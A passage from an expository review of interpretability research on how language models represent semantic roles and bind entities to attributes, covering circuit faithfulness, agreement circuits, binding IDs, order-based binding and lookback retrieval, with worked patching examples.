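faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(whole model) − M(nothing))

where M is accuracy. If the whole model scores 0.9, the circuit 0.65 and an empty circuit 0.2 (invented numbers), faithfulness is 0.45/0.7, or 0.64.

The headline result is that 28 nodes hold 89 to 92 percent of the attribution within the selected circuit, where a node is one attention head or one MLP layer. This is weak evidence of concentration, because in Pythia-1B the circuit has only 31 to 36 nodes by the end of training, so 28 nodes would hold 78 to 90 percent even if the attribution were spread evenly. The detailed results show some concentration, with the top 20 nodes holding about 90 percent, compared with 56 to 65 percent under an even spread.

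The final circuits have 18 to 22 nodes, and their diagrams show that only two to seven of these are attention heads. The rest must include most of the model's 16 MLP layers, which together contain about two-thirds of its weights outside the embeddings. The MLP part of these circuits is therefore hardly localised at all, although the attention part is compact.

The other headline figure is the overlap between the components that matter in different models, which ranges from 24 percent for Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M to 51 percent for Pythia-1B and Llama. The calculation matches components by layer and number. Head numbers are arbitrary in models trained separately, but an MLP layer has a counterpart in any model that has a layer with the same number. Pythia-1B and Llama each have 16 layers. If all 16 MLP layers are among the top 30 components in both models, they alone produce an overlap of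 36 percent (16 shared components out of 44 distinct ones). The overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether the models share a mechanism for roles.

Faithfulness at the end of training was about 0.64 for instruments and 0.78 for locations, so components outside the circuit also contribute. In principle, faithfulness can exceed 1, which means that the circuit scores higher than the whole model. This happens if the discarded components lower the right answer's score, as GPT-2's negative name movers do. A value above 1 isn't a sign of an especially good circuit, because the circuit shows how the model could do the task but leaves out part of what the model does, possibly including the cause of its errors.

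A ratio above 1 can also be an artefact of a small denominator. If the whole model scores 0.03, the circuit 0.05 and an empty circuit 0.01, faithfulness is 2, although neither the model nor the circuit can do the task. This is a concern early in training. Aljaafari and colleagues report that the instrument circuit became indispensable at step 32 of 143,000, when a Pythia model has learned very little. (By their criterion, the beneficiary circuit never became indispensable.) In the fully trained models the ratio can't exceed 1, because the prompts were chosen from those the model answers correctly, which makes the whole model's accuracy 1.

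The larger problem is that the study doesn't cover agent and patient. Its main results are for beneficiary, instrument, location and time, with additional ones for goal, source, path and topic. The courier and the package stay the same in both prompts of a pair, so the task doesn't require the model to identify who did what to whom. The model could succeed by associating "with the" with tools and "to the" with places. Aljaafari and colleagues tested for memorised phrases by replacing "with the" with "using the" or "by the", and making similar changes for locations. Faithfulness changed by only 0.02 and 0.05. This rules out dependence on one phrase, but a model that associates several prepositions with a class of nouns would pass the same test.

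### Neurons that respond to agents

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* does cover agents. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small models on Wikipedia text and tested them on QA-SRL, a dataset that expresses roles as questions. For a sentence about a dog taking a walk, the answer to "Who took a walk?" is the agent, and the answer to "What did someone take?" is the patient.

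To find out what the models had learned before seeing any such questions, Griffiths and Musolesi froze the transformer layers and trained a linear readout to mark where the answer begins and ends. In the largest model, the readout's overlap with the right answer (F1) was 44.7 percent, compared with 26.1 percent with untrained layers and 65.8 percent when the whole model was trained on the task. However, training the readout also changed the token embeddings. When they fixed every embedding except that of one separator token, the advantage over untrained layers fell from 18.6 points to 3.6, and the two smallest models had no significant advantage. The models seem to have learned something about roles from ordinary text, but not much that a linear readout can use directly.

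They then set to zero the weights of the neurons whose activity was most closely tied to agents. The table shows the effect on questions about agents.

| Model | Parameters | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the study | 0.4 million | −2.9 |
| Trained for the study | 3.2 million | −1.9 |
| Trained for the study | 19 million | +1.9 |
| Trained for the study | 57 million | +14.4 |
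| GPT-2 | 124 million | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | −0.8 |
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 |

Griffiths and Musolesi interpret the +14.4 as interference from the agent neurons, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from a single training run, and the model scored only 9.6 percent on agent questions beforehand, so it was barely doing the task. The GPT-2 and Pythia figures are averages over five runs, and in those models the effect fades to about zero. For Pythia-410M, the standard deviation of 1.5 points is larger than the effect. Removing random neurons did almost nothing in these models, so the agent neurons do matter in the smallest ones. The results are much better evidence that agent neurons matter less in larger models than that they interfere.

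The paper also concludes that larger models spread the work over more components. When the researchers disabled whole attention and MLP layers one at a time, 80 percent of the total effect came from an average of 2.3 of 4 layers in the smallest model and 21.3 of 48 in the larger GPT-2. The number of layers involved rises, but their share of the model falls from 58 to 44 percent. QA-SRL also uses natural sentences, in which word meanings reveal many of the answers, so some of the "agent neurons" may simply respond to words for people and animals.

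### Agreement as a model of a good explanation

Circuit research has made much more progress on subject–verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to match "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces the main route for agreement in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and a single attention head.

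Ten neurons in MLP layers 1 to 12 act at the subject. They are highly active for plural nouns, but about as active for singular nouns as for words that aren't nouns, so they work as plural detectors. Head 7 in layer 13 then carries the signal to the last token, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 change the preference between "is" and "are", some towards the right form and some away from it.

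To test the circuit, Yao and colleagues measured the log-probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, which was +3.48 in the untouched model. To measure how necessary the circuit is, they replaced its activations with their averages, which reduced the difference to +0.76, a loss of 78 percent. To measure how sufficient it is, they replaced its activations with those from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number, which moved the difference to −2.29. Changing the sentence itself moves it to −3.48, so the circuit produces (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83 percent, of the full change.

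One direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for its whole effect. The circuit also works on sentence types that weren't used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, it was 73 percent necessary and 82 percent sufficient. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

Yao and colleagues don't consider this circuit the complete mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal, and the circuit leaves out the first MLP layer, which may be where the model first computes the noun's number. Still, the circuit traces the information from noun to verb and predicts the effect of changing that information.

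The main route changes during training. Early on, it ran through two heads in layer 15, but by step 18,000 it ran through head 7 in layer 13, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. In ten training runs of Pythia-410M, none had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. The main circuit found in one version of a model may therefore not be the main one in the next.

But the same heads can serve several languages. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in models from five families while the models conjugated verbs in 29 languages. They compared heads only within the same model, which avoids the numbering problem above. Languages that mark person and number on the verb tended to depend on the same heads. English resembled them most in the third person singular, where it also adds an ending.

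A model can't determine who did what from agreement alone, because a verb agrees with its grammatical subject whether that subject is the agent or the patient. Agreement is also an easier problem than role assignment. The number of "keys" is available at the noun and a single yes-or-no signal is enough to represent it, while the role of "keys" depends on later words.

### Sentences with a displaced object

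In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Linking the two is part of working out whom the teacher liked, so a circuit that links them is closer to role assignment than a circuit for agreement is.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied seven constructions of this kind in Pythia and Gemma 3 models, including questions, relative clauses and clefts. They patched components between sentences with and without a filler. In Pythia-1B, the same three heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried information from the filler to the verb across the constructions. The pattern was different for control sentences about capital cities. It was also different for words like "any" and "ever", which need a context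 such as negation, and for these words the important components varied between constructions.

The model ended up using the shared heads even for rare constructions. Pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the dancer is listening to is", are about 15 times less common than embedded questions, and the model took longer to learn them, but it arrived at the same mechanism. Strengthening the components also made models better at judging which sentences are grammatical, which is good evidence that the models use them.

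But the experiment measured only whether the model expects another object. After "who the teacher liked", a full stop is likely and "her" is not. The heads could signal that the object has already appeared without recording who it was. Comparing "who liked the teacher" with "who the teacher liked" would test roles more directly, because "who" refers to the person doing the liking in the first and the person being liked in the second.

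### What an account of agent and patient would need

No published circuit study appears to contrast agent with patient directly across active and passive sentences. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses edge attribution on unfinished passive sentences whose verb suggests either a living agent or an inanimate cause. "The house was robbed by the" and "The house was flooded by the" would be such a pair. The circuits help select what kind of thing comes after "by", but they don't have to select between two people already mentioned. The paper states that its results don't establish how models assign roles in active sentences.

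Dawlah and colleagues contrasted agent and patient across several constructions, but they intervened on a part of the residual stream at one layer and didn't look for the components that write or read it. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, a removal at the noun cut accuracy on role questions to 74 percent, while the same removal at the end of the sentence had no effect. In sentences where the noun comes first, the model hasn't yet reached the words that determine the noun's role, so the removal can't have erased the role itself. It may instead have erased information about the noun that later layers use to assign the role.

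A full account would have to identify the components that detect the construction, combine it with information about the two people, and deliver the answer. The signal between these components could take at least two forms. It could carry the agent's identity, which would need many dimensions because the agent could be anybody. Or it could carry only an instruction such as "the agent is the second person mentioned", which would need only one dimension, as in agreement.

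Patching could tell these apart. Suppose a head writes something about roles at the full stop of "The lawyer saved the author." A researcher replaces that output with the head's output from another sentence, then asks the model who did the saving. The head's output can't simply be the answer, because the question comes after the full stop. The table lists the expected answer if the head carries the whole signal and the rest of the model still treats the sentence as active.

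| Sentence that supplies the output | Head carries the agent | Head carries the subject of "saved" | Head carries the first person mentioned | Head carries the agent's place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | lawyer | author | author | author |
| The author saved the lawyer. | author | author | author | lawyer |
| The lawyer was saved by the author. | author | lawyer | lawyer | author |
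| It was the author that the lawyer saved. | lawyer | lawyer | author | author |

All four rows together can separate the first three possibilities, but swapping the two people in an active sentence, as in the second row, is not enough by itself. Nobody has run such a test, even on the BERT head whose attention favours agents.

The test would also have to include questions that the model gets wrong. Aljaafari and colleagues, Gidi and colleagues and the animacy study all searched for circuits only in prompts that the model handled correctly. That is a sensible way to find a working mechanism, but it excludes errors, which aren't always rare. For example, Qwen3.6-27B answered only 79 percent of the role questions of Dawlah and colleagues correctly.

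Finally, the researcher should ask who was saved as well as who did the saving. If the patch swaps the roles, both answers should change. If only one changes, the head is probably just making one name more likely.

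## The marks that tie an entity to its attribute

Keeping two similar facts apart is a simpler binding task than telling agents from patients, and researchers know more about how models do it. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses short prompts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in.

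To answer "Bangkok", a model has to link Bob to Thailand and then recall Thailand's capital. Feng and Steinhardt call the people "entities" and the countries "attributes".

### Matching marks

They propose that the model labels each pair with an abstract mark, which they call a binding ID. The mark doesn't depend on which people or countries are in the pair.

1. The first pair gets mark 0 and the second gets mark 1.
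2. The vector at "Alice" represents both the name and mark 0, and the vector at "Bob" represents the name and mark 1.
3. The vectors at "France" and "Thailand" likewise represent a country and a mark.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose mark matches Bob's.

Two binding functions describe the stored vectors, one for an entity e with mark k and one for an attribute a with mark k. In the simplest version, both functions just add:

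Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(Alice) represents Alice wherever she appears in the list, and b_E(0) is the binding vector for the entity in the first pair. It can differ from the attribute's binding vector, b_A(0), as long as later layers treat the two as a match.

The model can bind a name to its mark by adding them, without a tensor product, because each token has its own residual stream. The sum at "Alice" contains only one name and one mark, so there is no other name or mark to confuse them with.

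### Swapping the stored vectors

If this account is right, a country's vector should work equally well in another prompt. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. If a second prompt began "Carol lives in the capital city of Japan", they would copy the vectors at "Japan", from every layer, over those at "France" in the first prompt. They would keep the vectors at later tokens of the context fixed so that the change couldn't spread through them.

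After such a swap, the model placed Alice in Tokyo and still placed Bob in Bangkok. The vector at "Japan" came from a prompt that didn't mention Alice, so it can't have encoded "belongs to Alice". It must have encoded something that first pairs have in common. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the person as well, questions about Carol produced "Tokyo", and questions about Alice produced roughly equal scores for the candidate cities. They call this property factorizability.

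A token's position in the text does not seem to determine which attribute the model ties to an entity. The models in this study use rotary position embeddings, which bring in position only when an attention head compares a query with a key, so a researcher can make the heads treat a vector as if it were somewhere else without changing the vector. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the apparent positions of the two people's vectors, one token at a time, until they had swapped places. If position determined the pairing, the models would have placed Alice in Bangkok, but their answers hardly changed.

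Moving the countries had a small effect. Whichever country came later got a higher score, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each country's median score before comparing the candidates. The correction uses no information about who lives where, so it can't supply the right answer by itself.

### Sending Bob to Paris

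The additive form makes a stronger prediction, which is that exchanging only the marks should exchange the pairs. The marks themselves can't be observed, but the difference between them can:

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two marks from 500 samples by subtracting the average vector of the first country from that of the second. Because many different countries appear in both places, the countries cancel out and only that difference remains.

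For a small example, let each vector consist of three invented numbers, two for the word and one for the mark. The mark is 1 in the first pair and 4 in the second:

- Alice = (2, 5, **1**) and France = (3, 1, **1**)
- Bob = (4, 2, **4**) and Thailand = (1, 6, **4**)

The difference between the marks is (0, 0, 3). Adding it to France gives (3, 1, 4), and subtracting it from Thailand gives (1, 6, 1). Both vectors still represent the same countries, but France now has Bob's mark, 4, so the model answers "Paris" when the question is about Bob.

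The last column of the table gives the real model's accuracy on questions about the first and the second person, counting the original answer as right.

| Marks exchanged | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Bob's city | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Bangkok | 99%, 100% |
| Countries | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Paris | 0%, 3% |
| People | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Paris | 0%, 1% |
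| Both | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Bangkok | 97%, 99% |

The edit reduced accuracy to almost zero, with the model systematically choosing the other country. Accuracy depends only on which of the two candidates scores higher, so an edit that merely damaged the model would have pushed accuracy towards 50 percent. Exchanging both sets of marks restored the right answers, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

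Exchanging the marks also affects answers that require an extra step of reasoning. In a harder task, the question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour Elizabeth likes, when the context says only that she lives in the capital of France. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, gave the right colour 73 percent of the time for the first person and 79 percent for the second. Exchanging either set of marks reduced both figures to between 24 and 28 percent, and exchanging both sets brought them back to 71 and 77 percent.

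Feng and Steinhardt also tried marks the model had not produced. They removed the difference between the two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added various combinations of binding vectors. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the two new marks were close together and was high when they were far apart. Many points in a continuous space work as marks if they are far enough apart, so the model doesn't seem to use a fixed set of labels.

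They speculate that attention heads compare the marks, since a head already scores how well a query matches a key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers some support. It isolates a part of the heads' queries and keys that represents the order of the entities, separate from a part that represents the words.

### Where the binding vectors transfer

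To test whether binding vectors work for more than people and countries, Feng and Steinhardt took prompts with three of each and replaced the binding vectors with ones estimated from a different task.

| Source of the marks | Example of a pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 88% |
| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 87% |
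| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | The square is green | 71% |
| Biographies | Alice, followed by a description of her career | 47% |
| Random vectors | | 31% |

Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The result for coloured shapes is the most surprising because the entity is a colour and the attribute is a shape. The result for parallel lists shows that the two members of a pair don't have to be next to each other.

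The low score for biographies is hard to interpret because a career description takes up many tokens and the method edits only the first. The marks may exist but be spread over tokens that the method doesn't reach. In the larger LLaMA and Pythia models, exchanging the marks worked on most of the tasks, and it worked better as the models grew.

Multiple-choice questions are a clearer exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a list of options before a film review:

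- C: Negative
- A: Positive

A second prompt swapped the letters, so that A meant "Negative" and C meant "Positive". Copying the vectors at the end of each option (the fragment "ative" or its counterpart, and the white space after it) from one prompt to the other reversed nearly all the answers. Those vectors must therefore have contained the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. If the model had used marks, the vector for "Negative" would have contained only the word and mark 0 in both prompts, and copying it would have changed nothing.

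A model could use either method for an agent and a patient. It could mark both people as participants in the same rescue, or store the lawyer's identity directly at "saved" or "author".

### Moving along the order of introduction

In all of these lists, the first entity goes with the first attribute and the second with the second, so the mark could encode either that an entity and an attribute belong together or just their positions in the list. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that it largely encodes position.

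One study used lists that put seven objects in seven boxes. One list begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ends with the unfinished sentence "Box Z contains the". The study took the vector at the box's name in the unfinished sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), the boxes lined up along one direction in the order they first appeared in the text.

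Moving a box's vector along that direction changed the model's answer about what the box contained. The table shows one of the paper's examples, where Box Z comes first and contains the coffee.

| Steps along the direction | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in that place in the list | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

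The model gives "map" twice and skips the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range along the direction, not a single point, so a step of fixed length can fall short of the next range or overshoot it. When they averaged over many lists, each object's score peaked at about the number of steps that matched its place. They found similar results in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

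One set of sentences comes close to the subject of agents and patients. It includes a list, written in the passive, in which Fran pushes a bed, Lan pushes a lever and Paris pushes a cord. The model completed "Person Fran pushes the" with "lever" after one step of the edit and "cord" after two. Both answers are wrong about who did what. The edit gives Fran someone else's object, but she is still the one who pushes, so these are not role-swap errors.

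The order is distinct from token position. When Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, the filler's length barely correlated with the boxes' places along the direction. In another test, they inserted a long run of "ah, ah, ah" after the first pair. If a step meant moving a few tokens to the right, it would now have pointed to an "ah", but the model still answered with the second object.

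In another set of lists, the objects and boxes are unrelated. One mentions an apple and then adds that "somewhere else there is Box E". The order of the boxes and the order of the objects along the direction matched almost as well as before. The direction therefore mainly represents order, and a model that finds Box E's contents by order doesn't need a separate record that the apple is in Box E.

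The earlier experiments also fit either explanation, because exchanging "first" and "second" in the vectors of two countries would make the model place Bob in Paris, just as exchanging two arbitrary labels would. Sentences that list the people and their countries in different orders, such as "Of Alice and Bob, the latter lives in France and the former in Thailand", could distinguish the two explanations.

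Later work mostly agrees that order matters. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models' reliance on content-independent order as a common finding. In the middle of longer lists, however, order becomes unreliable, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models then also retrieve the answer in other ways.

Models also seem to track the order of facts rather than the order of names. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, used lists that begin "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In three models, in 96 to 99 percent of cases, the vector at the end of a question was closer to the typical vector for the fact's place in the list than to the typical vector for the name's place. This fits a mark for each fact better than a count of the people mentioned.

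### One person in several relations

A single mark for each pair isn't enough when the same person is in several relations. Suppose a text introduces Brad's wife Ava, his child Jack, his teacher Paul and his boss Rob. A mark that only means "goes with Brad" would apply to all four, so it can't distinguish his teacher from his boss.

Feng and Steinhardt began to address this problem by testing sentences that link three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." Swapping the marks again reversed nearly all the answers. But one of the three things (here the country) was the same throughout each prompt, so the model still only had to distinguish two pairs.

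In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that each have three entities and four relations, which makes twelve attributes. They proposed that the model distinguishes the attributes by two numbers, an entity index and a relation index, which follow the order in which the text introduces the entities and relations. Each combination of the two indices is a cell.

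| | 1: spouse | 2: child | 3: teacher | 4: boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Brad** | Ava | Jack | Paul | Rob |
| **2: Gary** | Kim | Joe | Fred | Leo |
| **3: Mike** | Tara | Tom | Lee | Jake |

For example, Paul is in cell [1, 3]. Other texts were about where products come from, the cities people have lived in, their jobs, or the things they own. For each of the five subjects, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini turn 1,000 such tables into short stories to vary the wording.

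The experiments used Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A regression on the vectors at the attributes in a middle layer identified the few directions that best predict the entity index and the relation index. Two to five directions were enough for an almost perfect fit. Plotted along the best two, the attributes formed a rough grid, with the entity index increasing in one direction and the relation index in another.

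To test whether the model uses this grid, they asked questions that don't name the relation. For the table above, one such question is "given like Brad to Paul, Gary to?", and the answer is Fred. If the question contained the words "taught by", the model could answer it by finding the same words in the story. Here it has to work out the relation from the example of Brad and Paul, then apply it to Gary.

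Dai and colleagues then shifted one index at a time. Moving the vector at "Paul" from relation 3 to relation 4 should change the answer from Fred to Leo, Gary's boss. Moving the vector at "Gary" from entity 2 to entity 3 should change it to Lee, Mike's teacher. For all five subjects in both models, these shifts lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the expected one. These are average scores, which are weaker evidence than the share of answers that changed. Disturbing the grid's directions also reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

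A few attention heads in the middle layers contribute to the retrieval. When Dai and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with their averages, accuracy fell much more than when they did the same to random heads. They did not trace how the heads work together or how the model assigns the indices.

The relation index reflects more than an attribute's position in its sentence. When a story gives Gary's relations in a different order from Brad's, each of Gary's attributes keeps roughly the relation index set by Brad's attribute for the same relation. A regression fitted on stories with the original order predicted the indices in shuffled stories with an R² of about 0.8, and one fitted on shuffled stories predicted the indices in the original stories about as well.

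An attribute's vector also depends on what the relation means. Attributes in similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar vectors within the grid, and both differed from attributes after "hates being". This is promising for role assignment, since a model that handles "taught" and "was taught by" correctly must also treat them as different relations. But the comparison covered only relations that differ in meaning, not ones that differ in direction.

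It is less clear that all subjects share one grid. When Dai and colleagues used directions fitted on one subject to predict the indices in another, R² was typically between 0.45 and 0.8. The fit improved after they corrected for the change of subject, but they calculated the correction separately for each cell. This moves each cell's average vector to the right place wherever it started, so a better fit was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that the correction may contain information about the indices.

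The evidence from ordinary text is also limited. On Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with labelled relations, the regression recovered the indices better from passages that resembled the ones used to fit it.

### People who could fill either role

In most of these experiments, the meanings of the words make clear which member of a pair is the entity and which is the attribute. A country can't live in a person, and a bed can't push Fran. Swapping the marks can match an entity with the wrong attribute, but it doesn't switch who acts and who is acted on.

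A shared mark records only that two people belong to the same event, not which of them acted. Suppose that in "The lawyer saved the author. The judge saved the doctor," the lawyer and the author share one mark and the judge and the doctor share another. Exchanging the marks of the author and the doctor would make the model output that the lawyer saved the doctor, but no exchange of this kind would make the author the rescuer.

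The additive form leaves room for a record of roles, since b_E(0) and b_A(0) can be different vectors. A researcher could exchange these two within a single sentence:

lawyer: f(lawyer) + b_E(0) → f(lawyer) + b_A(0)

author: f(author) + b_A(0) → f(author) + b_E(0)

If the model then named the author as the rescuer, the difference between the two vectors would affect which role it assigns. But in an active sentence, that difference could still reflect only the order in which the two people are mentioned. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "lawyer" can't represent the role by itself, but the next token could help, because it is "saved" in the active sentence and "was" in the passive one. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token after an entity carries part of the entity's mark.

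In the stories about family and work, the entities and attributes are both people, and "Brad was taught by Paul" could in principle be reversed. But Brad always has a row of the table, and Paul is always in a cell. If the story went on to say that Paul was taught by Lee, Paul would need both a cell in Brad's row and a row of his own. Dai and colleagues say their work doesn't address how a model assigns indices when an entity becomes an attribute.

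Zhou came closest to the missing test, using lists such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David. Emma loves Frank." with five verbs, including "trusts" and "helps". Each question asked for one of the two people in a fact, as in "Whom does Alice love?" or "Who loves Bob?" Zhou measured how the vector at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from one person to the other, averaged these changes, and added the average to that vector in prompts with new lists and new names. When this worked, the model answered "Whom does Alice love?" with "Alice", as if the question had been "Who loves Bob?"

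This worked 52 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 65 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 34 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, while random changes produced the intended answer in at most 1.7 percent of cases. The change was similar for all five verbs, so these models represent in a fairly general way which participant a question asks for.

But each person in Zhou's lists appears in only one fact and on only one side of the verb. The sentences in this test are also active, so the vector could mean "agent", "subject" or "the person mentioned first". A harder list would be "Alice loves Bob. Bob loves Carol. Carol loves Alice.", plus a passive version of each sentence. Everyone in that list both loves and is loved, so a model can't answer from a single fixed mark for each person.

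Dawlah and colleagues used sentences in which the same two people could fill either role, but they edited directions fitted to roles rather than binding vectors. No published study appears to have swapped binding vectors in such sentences.

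## How a model retrieves the doer or the thing acted on

Marks that tie Bob to Thailand are useful only if the model can retrieve Thailand when a question mentions Bob. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this kind of retrieval in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories about two people working in a restaurant. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes her container holds.

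### Addresses and pointers

Prakash and colleagues call the pattern they found a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where the attendant pins one copy of a number to the coat and gives the owner the other.

1. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "the second person", to two places.
2. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token, next to content that the model may need later (the payload).
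3. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later token where the model needs the content.
4. In an attention head, the pointer produces a query and the address produces a key that matches it. The head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload.

The model uses two lookbacks in a row to answer the question about Carla. The vector at "coffee" contains an address and a payload. The address consists of the order marks of Carla and her container, and the payload is the drink's order mark, "the second drink". The question supplies a pointer that matches the address, so the final token receives "the second drink". That mark acts as the pointer in the second lookback, which fetches the word "coffee".

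To test this account, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story that introduces Carla and her container first and replaces both drinks, so that the right answer is "tea". They then copied the final token's vector from the second story into the first.

| Layers patched | Answer to the first story | What the copied vector seems to contain |
|---|---|---|
| None | coffee | |
| 34 to 52 | beer | "the first drink" |
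| After 56 | tea | the word "tea" |

"Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories, and it doesn't occur in the second, so the copied vector can't have contained the word. It must have contained something like an instruction to fetch the first drink, which the model then applied to the first story.

In another test, Prakash and colleagues changed the address and payload instead of the pointer. They reversed the order of the two sentences, then copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story onto the same words in the original. Only the words' marks changed, but copying the vectors in layers 33 to 38 switched the answer to "beer".

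They suggest that models learn lookbacks because a model processes a story before the question is available. It can store an address next to anything that might matter and fetch the content later if a question requires it. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. As in several of the circuit studies, they used only examples that the model had answered correctly, with 80 stories in each experiment.

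### One patch, three possible answers

With two people, an order mark is enough to find the right drink. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer lists and found that models combine three kinds of pointer. Their method is easiest to see with two short prompts, each of which lists what four people love and then asks about one of them:

| Prompt | First fact | Second fact | Third fact | Fourth fact | Question |
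|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The right answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers arranged the lists so that each kind of pointer would lead to a different word. They then copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the destination prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

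| Mechanism | What the pointer identifies | Answer in the destination prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second fact | jam |
| Lexical | the fact that mentions Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |
| No effect of the patch | | tea |

The reflexive mechanism needs another check, because the model would also answer "pie" if the copied vector already contained the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source prompt so that its answer was a word missing from the destination prompt, such as "cod". The model no longer gave the source's answer, as expected if the vector only points to a word in the prompt. When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model did give the missing word, so it can answer with words that are absent from the destination prompt.

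The main experiment covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten tasks, which included sentences about who drove which vehicle where and who filled which glass with what.

### The middle of a long list

With 20 facts in the list, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the pointer identified a fact near the beginning or end. In the middle, it explained only about 20 percent of the answers. Many of the others matched none of the three predictions exactly but came from facts close to the one the positional pointer identified, with nearer facts supplying more of these answers than distant ones. For example, a pointer to the ninth fact might produce the answer from the eighth or tenth.

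This may be because the model's vectors for the middle facts overlapped, and they overlapped more as the list grew, but a probe could easily identify the first and last facts by their place in the list. The results hardly changed when the researchers padded shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until they were as long as the list of 20, so length in tokens wasn't the main cause.

These near misses come from patched runs, which are designed to make the three pointers identify different facts. In an ordinary prompt, they all identify the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer identify the same fact as one of the others, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer from that fact. The other mechanisms can therefore usually correct for a blurred position.

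The correction becomes less reliable in long texts. With up to 500 tokens of filler between facts, the lexical mechanism had less effect. Positional information nearly disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

### Adding the three signals

They also wrote a formula that predicts how the three pointers combine. It gives each fact i in the list a score:

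Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The positional, lexical and reflexive pointers identify facts i_P, i_L and i_R respectively. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so neighbouring facts get part of the positional score. Its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P/n, where n is the number of facts, so the curve can be wider when i_P is in the middle of the list. 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive pointers each raise the score of a single fact.

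As an example with invented weights, let w_pos = 5, σ = 1, w_lex = 3 and w_ref = 0.5. The patch described above then gives these scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities:

| Answer | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1.2 | 3 | 0 | 4.2 | 82% |
| jam | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 9% |
| pie | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 7% |
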